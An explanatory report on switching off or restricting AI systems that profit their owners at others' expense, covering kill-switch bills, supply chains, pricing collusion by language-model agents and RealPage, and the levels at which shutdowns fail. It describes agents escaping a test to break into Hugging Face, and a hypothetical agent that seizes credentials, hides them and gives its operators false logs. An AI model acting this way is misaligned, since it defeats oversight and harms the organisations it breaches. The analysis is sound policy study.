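# Unplugging or Restricting a Powerful AI That Serves Narrow Commercial Interests, and the Risk of Political Backlash

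## What it means to unplug a commercial AI

Unplugging an AI system, more precisely called shutdown, means stopping it from running or answering for everyone it serves. Most shutdown proposals concern a system that has escaped human control. In principle, at least, people could also shut down a system that works as its owner wishes and makes money at other people's expense. The machinery of such a system is easier to reach than that of an escaped one, but the people who control it have a reason to leave it on.

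"Can't we just unplug it?" is a common reply to warnings about dangerous AI. The essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* came out of a visit to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, where officials asked whether they could do that if an AI got too dangerous. The question contains four others: whether anyone can stop the system, who has the authority to stop it, whether those people would do it, and whether they should, given what everyone who uses the system would lose.

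Answering one of these four questions does little to settle the others. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, who thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer also thinks that companies have incentives not to use such a switch, because a shutdown has competitive and operational downsides. A system may therefore keep running even though it is easy to stop. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, similarly described an off-switch for the most advanced AI as technical, institutional and legal capability, separate from the political will to use it. On authority and justification, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill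 switches but leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be right.

### From the developer to the user

The most powerful AI systems run in corporate data centres, not on the phones and laptops people use to access them. Turning off a phone therefore does nothing to the system, according to *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The data centre has no single plug that would shut the system down, because a strong system runs across many computers at once, as Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

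Making an AI system and delivering it to users usually involves several firms. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model by running data through a program and adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the program gives useful output. These numbers, called the model weights, are saved in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure often supplies the hardware. Other firms rent access to the model and build it into their own products, so an end user may reach the same model directly from its developer or through another firm's service, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes.

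In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) name the links in this chain. The developer creates the model, a deployer adapts it to a particular purpose, a user such as a bank puts it to work, and a recipient experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. If the bank's system turns down a loan, the applicant is the recipient. Recipients matter to the question of unplugging because, unlike dissatisfied users, they have no subscription to cancel and can only ask somebody else to act.

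That somebody is hard to identify. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not what people will use the models for. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically skilled. Users understand their own business but may not know about faults already known to firms earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single entity controls the whole chain. In a shutdown, each firm can therefore stop its own part. The bank can drop the product, the developer can cut off the deployer, and the cloud company can cut off the developer. Even within one business, it is often unclear who should act. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to shut off AI that is part of a company's software.

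AI agents add a further complication, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already started. An agent is a model joined to a piece of software, the harness, which connects it to files, accounts and tools, as Homeland Security News Wire explains in *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. It can send an email to a supplier, while an ordinary chatbot only drafts it. If an agent has passed a payment instruction to another system, for example, the payment may still go through after the agent is stopped, as Gulf News notes in *AI’s kill switch*.

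The AI supply chain is long, but much of it runs through a few firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted the ties between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of the ties between companies, and about 86% of those in computing power and hardware. These figures count reported relationships and do not directly measure revenue. The search also began from 36 large model providers, so it best covers the organisations around them. Even so, there are a few places where one decision would reach a great many products, and it would stop the harmless ones along with the harmful one.

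All of this assumes that the developer has kept the model's weights private. Once a developer publishes them, making the model open-weight, it cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. An authority with the right powers could still order a firm to stop running an open-weight model for profit, but the order would not stop anyone else who has a copy.

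### Commercial harm, misuse and loss of control

A hypothetical retailer offers customers a shopping assistant, built on a rented model, that steers them towards whatever earns the retailer most. It presses hardest on customers whose messages show that they are short of money. The assistant is not malfunctioning, but it serves narrow commercial ends, meaning that it pursues its owner's profit or market position where this conflicts with the interests of users or the public.

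Suppose instead that a fraudster opens an account and gets the assistant to write messages that trick strangers out of their savings. This is misuse by a customer, and the retailer has its own reasons to dislike it. Or suppose that the assistant, working as an agent, obtains passwords nobody gave it and keeps placing orders after the retailer has withdrawn its access. That would be a small-scale loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's definition of loss of control, in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

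The cases call for different remedies. In *AI Kill Switches*, written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) observe that a provider can deal with a malicious customer by blocking an address or closing off access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination. Neither approach fits the pushy shopping assistant, because there is no malicious customer to block and the assistant has not escaped. It harms ordinary customers, so the product itself has to change.

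In one respect, commercial harm is the easiest of the three to stop. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure because the latter two have owners whom an authority can order to act. A company that profits from its system is such an owner. It knows where the system runs and holds the passwords, so it is best placed to switch the system off, but it also gains from leaving it on. A retailer that discovers the fraudster loses little by closing one account. If it discovers the effect of its own sales pitch, it would have to give up the income that the pitch brings in.

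Commercial reluctance to shut down an AI extends beyond this case. Colgan and colleagues list it among the reasons a developer might fail to stop even a runaway system, and *Can we just pull the plug?* says that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. The latter is a work of advocacy, and Vermeer's remark about incentives is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Still, this reluctance does not require bad faith, since a manager whose pay depends on a product may sincerely believe that its benefits outweigh its harms and so decline to withdraw it.

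Standard lists of AI dangers give little space to systems that harm people by working as their owners intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy, but has no separate category for such systems.

The cases can also be hard to tell apart, and agents make this more likely. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy (setting the aim), which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy (finding the means), which the agent has. One danger they mention is that an agent will put its user's aims above the interests of others, such as customers. For example, a retailer might ask only for higher sales and get a method of selling that no employee designed or would have approved. A fair test of whether the owner wanted the harm is probably what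 the owner does on learning of it. If the retailer keeps the method and the money, the case has become one of narrow commercial ends, even if it didn't start as one.

### Between a limit and a shutdown

The most extreme option is to switch a system off for everybody. Restriction covers everything short of that, such as barring a use, a feature or a group of users, or slowing the service down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers the same range, with provisions for making developers "throttle, suspend, or shut down" a system, as ITPro reports in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A kill switch, in the narrow sense, is a technical means of rapid shutdown prepared in advance, like the safety systems that halt a refinery when conditions turn hazardous. Recent bills have broadened the term to include an official's legal power to order the use of such a mechanism.

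Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. For the shopping assistant, this might mean banning the use of signs of financial distress and leaving everything else running. But restrictions do not always stay small. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, the order led to a worldwide shutdown because the company could not check nationality at scale.

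The more people, firms or public services depend on an AI system, the more a shutdown hurts. Dependence here means how much worse off they would be if the system stopped, given the available substitutes. An obscure system inside a hospital's records system may create much more dependence than a popular assistant with five close rivals. Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to rely on the same few models and so have more to lose from a switch-off. This is a vendor's opinion, but the reasoning is plausible because keeping several suppliers costs money.

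*Can't we just unplug it?* treats dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to stop. The others are rapidity (its power grows faster than people can react), imperceptibility (nobody notices the danger in time), robustness (no single failure brings it down), defence (it can resist or deter an attempt) and expansionism (it copies itself or grows). Several apply to a commercial system even if it hasn't gone rogue. The essay counts public relations and legal protection as forms of defence, and gives large companies as an example of entities that have them. It also says developers competing for market share have an incentive to make people depend on their systems, so ordinary commercial success makes a later shutdown more disruptive.

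The essay argues that anything a shutdown would harm is valuable to someone, who therefore has some reason to resist. This is the root of user backlash, meaning protest, evasion or political pressure from people who lose access to a system. The essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems and concern for their welfare will produce perhaps as much pressure against unplugging as economic dependence does.

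Public backlash, by contrast, is organised or violent hostility to AI, its makers or its infrastructure, arising from perceived harm. It can grow when people conclude that nobody will act on their complaints. A government risks user backlash if it shuts down a popular system and public backlash if it lets a harmful one run. Restricting the system may lower both risks, or it may annoy users without satisfying anyone else.

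### Why the question became live in 2026

Some of the pressure for AI kill switches came before any dramatic incident. In an interview that aired on 15 April, Fox Business asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he answered that "there should be". The Future of Life Institute welcomed his answer in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and two days later members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Hall reports that by mid-September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also suggesting mandatory kill switches. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll from the same month in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.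 Because those answers concern extinction and the pace of research, they are weak evidence of how people would feel about losing a product they use every day.

In November a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials order the emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It is less clear whether the power would cover a system that is earning money as planned, since the company could argue that nothing has gone awry.

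## How an AI that serves its owner's profit can harm others

An AI system can hurt people while doing what its owner asked. The owner picks something measurable to increase, such as time spent in an app, rent per flat or sales per visitor. The system tries different ways of raising that number and keeps the ones that work. Some work because they harm other people. The number doesn't measure this harm, so nothing steers the system away from it, and an owner who looks only at the number will see an improvement.

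To write this down, let P be the owner's profit, U the benefit that users get beyond what they pay, and E the harm to everyone else. The owner picks the option with the largest P. Society's gain is

W = P + U − E

and the option with the largest P may have a small W, or even a negative one.

Suppose the retailer with the shopping assistant can run it in three ways. The numbers below are invented and are in thousands of dollars a week. E stands for costs such as debts that customers' relatives end up paying.

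| What the assistant does | P | U | E | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers requests only | 10 | 20 | 1 | 29 |
| Also suggests useful extras | 14 | 21 | 2 | 33 |
| Presses customers who are short of money | 16 | 9 | 6 | 19 |

The retailer will choose to press its poorer customers, because this earns it 2 more than suggesting extras. Customers lose 12 and their relatives lose 4, so the total falls by 14. But when the retailer goes from answering requests to suggesting useful extras, its profit and the total both rise. Profit-seeking becomes harmful when a further gain in profit is smaller than the loss it causes other people.

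The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. If a landlord raises the rent by $25 and the tenant stays, P goes up by 25, U goes down by 25, and W does not change. W falls only if the higher rent leaves flats empty. Most tenants would still call the increase a harm, so U and E need to be examined separately as well as the total.

Designers sometimes openly leave users' interests out of the goal they set for a system. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) covers ways to place advertisements in the answers of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It defines "social welfare" as the advertisers' gains plus the platform's. The paper separately calls for advertisements not to deceive anyone, but a system built to maximise social welfare in this sense would not count the benefit to a user who bought the right thing.

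### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media companies commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, repost, reply to or linger over each one. Engagement is easy to measure, and it keeps people in front of advertisements. But it is a less reliable guide to what people want, because they also stop to read things that annoy them. Similarly, a companion chatbot whose owner wants long conversations can prolong them by encouraging users to become attached to it.

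In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter (now X) showed users with what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging how angry or partisan each one was, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

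The engagement ranking showed people angrier tweets than the newest-first list did, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings ordinarily vary). The tweets it selected also expressed more hostility between political camps, by 0.24, and left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents, by 0.17. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had already found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but users rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 lower than those in the newest-first list.

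Milli and colleagues also made a list of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking. However, most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. In the formula, ranking by what users say they want would probably raise U, but it might do little about E if the harm to others is political division.

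The size of that harm is uncertain. The audit took a single snapshot, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it did not measure Twitter's profit. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. The audit is good evidence that engagement ranking shows people more hostility than they ask for, but much weaker evidence that this harms society.

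### Software that sets prices

The evidence on pricing software is stronger than the evidence on political anger, because prices are easier to measure. Competition for customers normally keeps prices down. If each seller lets a profit-maximising program set its prices, the programs may learn that undercutting is unprofitable, and buyers then pay more even though the sellers never agreed to raise prices. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Their programs needed long and costly training, which made it doubtful that real firms would use them.

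Large language models remove that obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer set up a market with two firms and gave each one an AI agent to choose its price. Each run lasted 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit (price minus unit cost, multiplied by units sold). The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

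The researchers compared the results with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, the two firms together earn as much as a single owner of both could. Prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on how the instructions were worded. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices rose less. When they only repeated that profit came first, the firms' combined profit came close to the monopoly level. The main runs used GPT-4, now an old model, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

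Part of the explanation is the threat of a price war. A price cut wins customers today, but it may lead the rival to cut its own price for several rounds. Agents tended to answer cuts with cuts. In their written plans for the next move, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans had an effect, Fish and colleagues reran the simulations from an earlier point after replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The resulting prices were substantially higher.

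High prices in such simulations can also fall. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that agents with identical set-ups priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competitors or setting language models against Q-learning programs broke up the collusion, but using models of different sizes did not. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when the firms use different kinds of pricing agent, so the two studies don't fully agree about mixed markets. Both are simulations, so their percentages do not carry over to actual shops.

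*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied real prices at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. An earlier version of the study, a 2020 working paper, found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. This suggests that the software did more than help stations judge demand, which should have helped stations without competitors too. The working paper also found that where two stations shared a market, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did.

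### The RealPage case

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. White House economists estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that landlords used one of RealPage's pricing algorithms for nearly one in four rentals in US apartment buildings. The software's recommendations also affect tenants, who don't use it themselves.

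Such software can raise rents in two ways. It may help each landlord follow the market more closely, or it may lead landlords to charge as though they were one firm. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, separated the two with data on rents, vacancies and software use in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They first looked at the recession, because a landlord who follows the market closely should cut rents when demand drops, while landlords who act as one firm should keep them up. From 2008 to 2010, rents were lower and fewer flats were empty in buildings with the software than in comparable buildings. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, their rents were higher and more of their flats were empty. The software did help landlords respond to the market, and in bad years this benefited tenants.

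The paper then estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. The observed rents fitted joint profit-seeking among landlords with the same software better than each landlord seeking its own profit. The paper found no such pattern between landlords who used different software. The coordination was worth an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019, across 4.2 million flats. That comes to about $1.26 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion the paper gives.

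Calder-Wang and Kim say that they did not observe landlords coordinating and cannot judge whether anyone broke the law. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that pooled information changes rents without collusion, and develop a method for distinguishing information sharing from collusion. An article on the news site PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, offers a reason why the $25 is small. When buildings are nearly full, tenants who dislike one landlord's rent have few empty flats to move to, so landlords already lose few tenants to each other and have less to gain by coordinating.

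Tenants alleged that landlords had fed private rent data into RealPage's software and used its recommendations to raise rents together. US law treats a plain agreement to fix prices as illegal without further inquiry. The court declined to apply that rule and instead used the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs a practice's effects on competition. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), it did so partly because the landlords had not communicated directly and had not fully handed their pricing over to the algorithm. Pricing agents that act on their own would weaken the second reason, but landlords would still not be communicating directly.

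The US government's own case ended in a restriction. Under the settlement that the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage may keep selling its software but may not use competitors' private data when the software calculates a rent. It may train its models on private data only if the data are at least a year old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025) adds that a monitor will watch the company for three years. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025) notes that the deal includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing. Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

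Tenants got money from the landlords instead. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The payments will depend partly on the estimated overcharge in each local market, which ranges from 2% to 13%. About $222 million remains after lawyers' fees and other deductions, but before the cost of administering the settlements. The landlords deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the tenants' claims against RealPage continue.

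The whole fund is less than a third of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for a single year, although the class period covers seven years. The comparison is rough, because the settlements cover only some landlords and the estimate may be wrong. But if the comparison is even roughly right, such a lawsuit comes too late and costs too little to change an owner's calculation of P much.

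### Chatbots and agents that favour the seller

Advertising has brought the same conflict to chatbots. A lawyer or trustee owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their best interest. Chatbots have no such duty to their users and could put an advertiser first without the user knowing, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). The paper proposes that a chatbot disclose a conflict of interest and, if the conflict is serious enough, decline to answer. Grok, for instance, might remind anyone who asks about Elon Musk that Musk's company made it.

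OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should stay separate from a chatbot's ordinary answers and should not influence them. Separation may not be enough, because advertising is harder to recognise inside a chatbot's reply than beside a list of search results. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tang and colleagues in which users could fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's reply even when the reply disclosed them.

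*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models, and found that a request for a table, about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), removed the sponsorship effect in every model. Users therefore have an easy defence if they suspect they need it. The exception was harmful sponsored products, which the paper identifies as the case for policy. For example, a comparison of bad loans does not protect someone who should not borrow at all.

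Agents that shop on a user's behalf make favouritism harder to spot, because the user may see only the purchase and not the alternatives. Sellers have a reason to try to influence these agents, and advertising aimed at agents already exists. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver advertisements to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools.

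All this evidence is more limited than the evidence on rents. Experiments can show that a model will favour a sponsor under some conditions, but not how often commercial chatbots do so or how much it harms their users.

### Benefits, and what competition can correct

Defenders of commercial AI can fairly answer that profit is also why these systems exist and why people like them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* cites OpenAI figures of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million consumer subscribers. Subscribers' payments are decent evidence that U is positive for them, since they could stop paying. Free use is weaker evidence because, as the Twitter audit found, people may spend more time on something without valuing everything they see there.

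In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, limiting advertising makes answers less cluttered but also reduces the income that pays for better answers. The platform responds by redesigning its free and paid versions. Under some conditions, consumers benefit more from a moderate limit than from a total ban or no limit. This result is theoretical, but it counts against the assumption that the strictest rule protects users most.

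Competition also helps, within limits. It brought down high prices in the simulations by Keppo and colleagues, and in the German study, a firm that bought the software could not raise the market's margins if its rival had not bought it. A chatbot that recommends poor products may also lose customers to one that doesn't, if customers can tell the difference. But competition rewards a firm for pleasing whoever chooses its product. Landlords choose rent software, so a rival to RealPage would win them over by earning them more, and their tenants' losses would not make the software less attractive to them.

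### What greater capability changes

A more capable system can do the same harm to more people at once. A change to a widely used model reaches all its users on the same day, many more people than a dishonest salesman reaches in his shop. RealPage had this kind of reach with software far less capable than a current language model.

More capable AI also leaves people less time to react. The language-model agents reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, without the long training that Q-learning needs, and an online shop could in principle make that many price changes quickly. By contrast, the tenants' case against RealPage and its customers began in 2022 and was still not over in the autumn of 2026. Better models alone do not seem to fix the problem, since GPT-5.2 behaved much as GPT-4 had.

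Persuasion may matter even more, though the argument for this rests mostly on reasoning. Unlike an engagement ranking, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot can write its own messages, fit them to what a user has just revealed about money or health, and try again when the user objects. If its target is sales, becoming more persuasive will probably raise P, but whether that also raises U depends on what the chatbot is selling.

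The last change is in who holds power. Joseph Jones, a media scholar, argues in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* that people should worry less about the technology than about those who own it. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) argues more broadly that a few large firms use their data, computing power and money to outspend or buy competitors. It also argues that AI can strengthen its owners even when it works badly, so their power doesn't depend only on how capable the AI is. The institute campaigns against these firms, and its report is an argument rather than a measurement.

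If that is right, profit from one system helps its owner remove the competition that might have corrected it. After RealPage bought its main rival in December 2017, more than 95% of the landlords who used such software were its customers. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect of the purchase on rents by 2019, but RealPage was still running the two programs separately then.

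## What can be switched off, and where a shutdown fails

The retailer, the model's developer and the cloud company can each stop the shopping assistant by withdrawing their part of it. If all three refuse, a network company could cut the data centre's connections, or a utility could cut its electricity. A shutdown further down this list also stops more services unrelated to the assistant.

Feldgoise and colleagues call these places intervention levels. The owner of each level has technical control over the switch, and may be neither the AI's developer nor the company that sells it. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For instance, a network company can block one address or many, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

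Colgan and colleagues arrange similar measures as a ladder of six rungs, designed for an AI that has escaped. On the first rung, developers and deployers watch for trouble, which stops nothing by itself. The table shows the other five in order. The actors and failures come from Colgan and colleagues, but the column on what else stops is inferred from how such services work.

| Action | Who controls it | What else stops | How it can fail |
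|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke accounts and credentials | Developer, cloud company | Little, if the account serves one product | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| Stop the model service | Developer | Every product that relies on the service | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Close the data centre | Data centre operator | Other customers' services in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
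| Cut network links | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, data centre operator | Everything else that uses those links | One missed path keeps the system connected |
| Cut electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | The whole site | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

### Accounts and credentials

An agent can do little in the outside world without credentials, the passwords and tokens that let it into other systems. Revoking them leaves the model running but stops the agent from using those systems. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the company's claim about its own product.

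This is the most precise level, provided somebody has a complete list of the credentials. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which nobody has one. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

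A shopping assistant that does what its owner wants has no hidden accounts of this kind. The retailer issued the assistant's credentials and can cancel them. Restrictions that depend on who the user is are harder to apply precisely, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it could not separate foreign nationals from everyone else.

### The model service

A developer can also stop answering requests to a model. If a bank's fraud checks and a school's reading tutor use the same model as the shopping assistant, those services stop too. The developer can limit the damage by cutting off only one customer, or by withdrawing one version of the model and leaving the others available.

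A developer's off switch doesn't work on copies that run on other people's computers. In the invented case, the developer had licensed its model for private use. The contract governed what the firm could build and sell, but the developer had no control over the adapted agent or the computers it ran on, so it could not shut the agent down. A licensed copy is still easier to deal with than an open-weight model, because the developer at least knows who has it.

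Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that controlling powerful models could become impossible once they spread.

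### The data centre

Many firms rent space in somebody else's data centre, so closing the building also stops other tenants' services. The operator may refuse to close it or may be impossible to reach in time. A court order could overcome a refusal, but getting one would take time.

Responders also have to know which building to close. Barnett and colleagues point out that an authority can only inspect or shut down AI chips it can find. They grade possible tools by technical readiness. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and installing controls there, such as kill switches for chips, all get the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdles. Chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their own use get the lowest grade, which means they don't yet have working prototypes.

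Axios describes a 2024 design of this kind, in which a chip runs only if it has a valid licence. It reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. This assessment is somewhat more optimistic than the grade. The grades are preliminary estimates, and a high one means only that a government could use the tool, whether or not any does.

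A large online service rarely depends on one building. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and *Can’t we just unplug it?* notes that they plan for somebody pulling the power supply on some of their machines. If one site closes, the service may move its work to another. The owner can prevent this by shutting down every site at once. If an official closes one building without the owner's help, customers may hardly notice.

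### Network links

Cutting a building's network links leaves its computers running but stops them from reaching anyone. Colgan and colleagues doubt that this would work on an escaped agent. Responders would have to contact many private companies, and a single missed path could keep the agent connected. The legal powers to order such a cutoff are also ill-suited, untested or both.

A commercial service is more vulnerable to a network cut than an escaped agent is, because it needs its customers to reach it. If the network companies block most of the routes to the shopping assistant, the retailer will earn little from the few connections that remain. A partial cut could therefore put a product out of business even though it would fail to contain an escaped agent. But it would also cut off whatever else uses the same links, unless the network companies can block the product's own addresses.

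### Electricity

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. It may also not work, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

Some data centres now generate much of their own electricity, which weakens this option further. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The article also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres may have to get up to 58% of their power from alternative sources if they keep expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid. Turbines still need gas, so a fuel supplier could in principle cut off a site's power where the utility could not.

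Disconnecting a large site could also disturb the grid. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* reports that one gigawatt is about the demand of a city the size of Boston. Sudden swings in data centres' power demand already damage their generators and batteries and may threaten the wider grid. Malik does not discuss emergency shutdowns, but an abrupt one would be the same kind of swing.

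Cutting the power would matter only if the higher rungs had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer might be unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that the situation was serious. An AI working against its operators could try to cause all four at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. For a product that merely makes money at other people's expense, the developer's refusal is by far the most likely.

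The paper considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. Even in this case, it calls a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and says a government facing an unwilling company would probably have to go through the courts. In a civilisational emergency, it suggests, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

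### Stopping a component or a process

None of these measures reverses what a system has already done, such as sending a payment or recommending a rent. If RealPage's rent software stopped tonight, tenants would still owe the rents in the leases they have signed, and landlords could keep using its last recommendations.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. A process may include several models, ordinary software and people who act on the models' output. If one of five copies of an agent stops, the other four will carry on unless they depend on it. Harm can also come from how parts interact, even when each works as its designers intended, as with the pricing programs in the previous section.

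The simple case for an off switch assumes that people identify the dangerous activity in time, that it runs on components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that these assumptions often hold. People can disconnect a model that runs on known computers and has clear limits on what it can do. The assumptions are less likely to hold when harm builds up slowly or an essential service depends on the system.

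A shutdown plan has to identify every component that must stop, who can authorise the shutdown, how the remaining parts will react and which functions must continue by other means. Spare systems can help or hurt. A hospital with an independent booking system can switch off its AI scheduler without turning patients away, but a backup copy of the same scheduler would repeat the harm.

A late shutdown may still be worthwhile because it prevents further bad loans or misleading sales and gives investigators a chance to work out what happened. But it doesn't compensate past customers, and the records needed to do that may be on the same computers as the system.

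### Noticing the harm and tracing its source

A switch is useful only after someone has noticed a problem, found its source and decided to act. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, these steps took longer than the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents responsible, but it took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that they were probably its own. It then moved to contain them.

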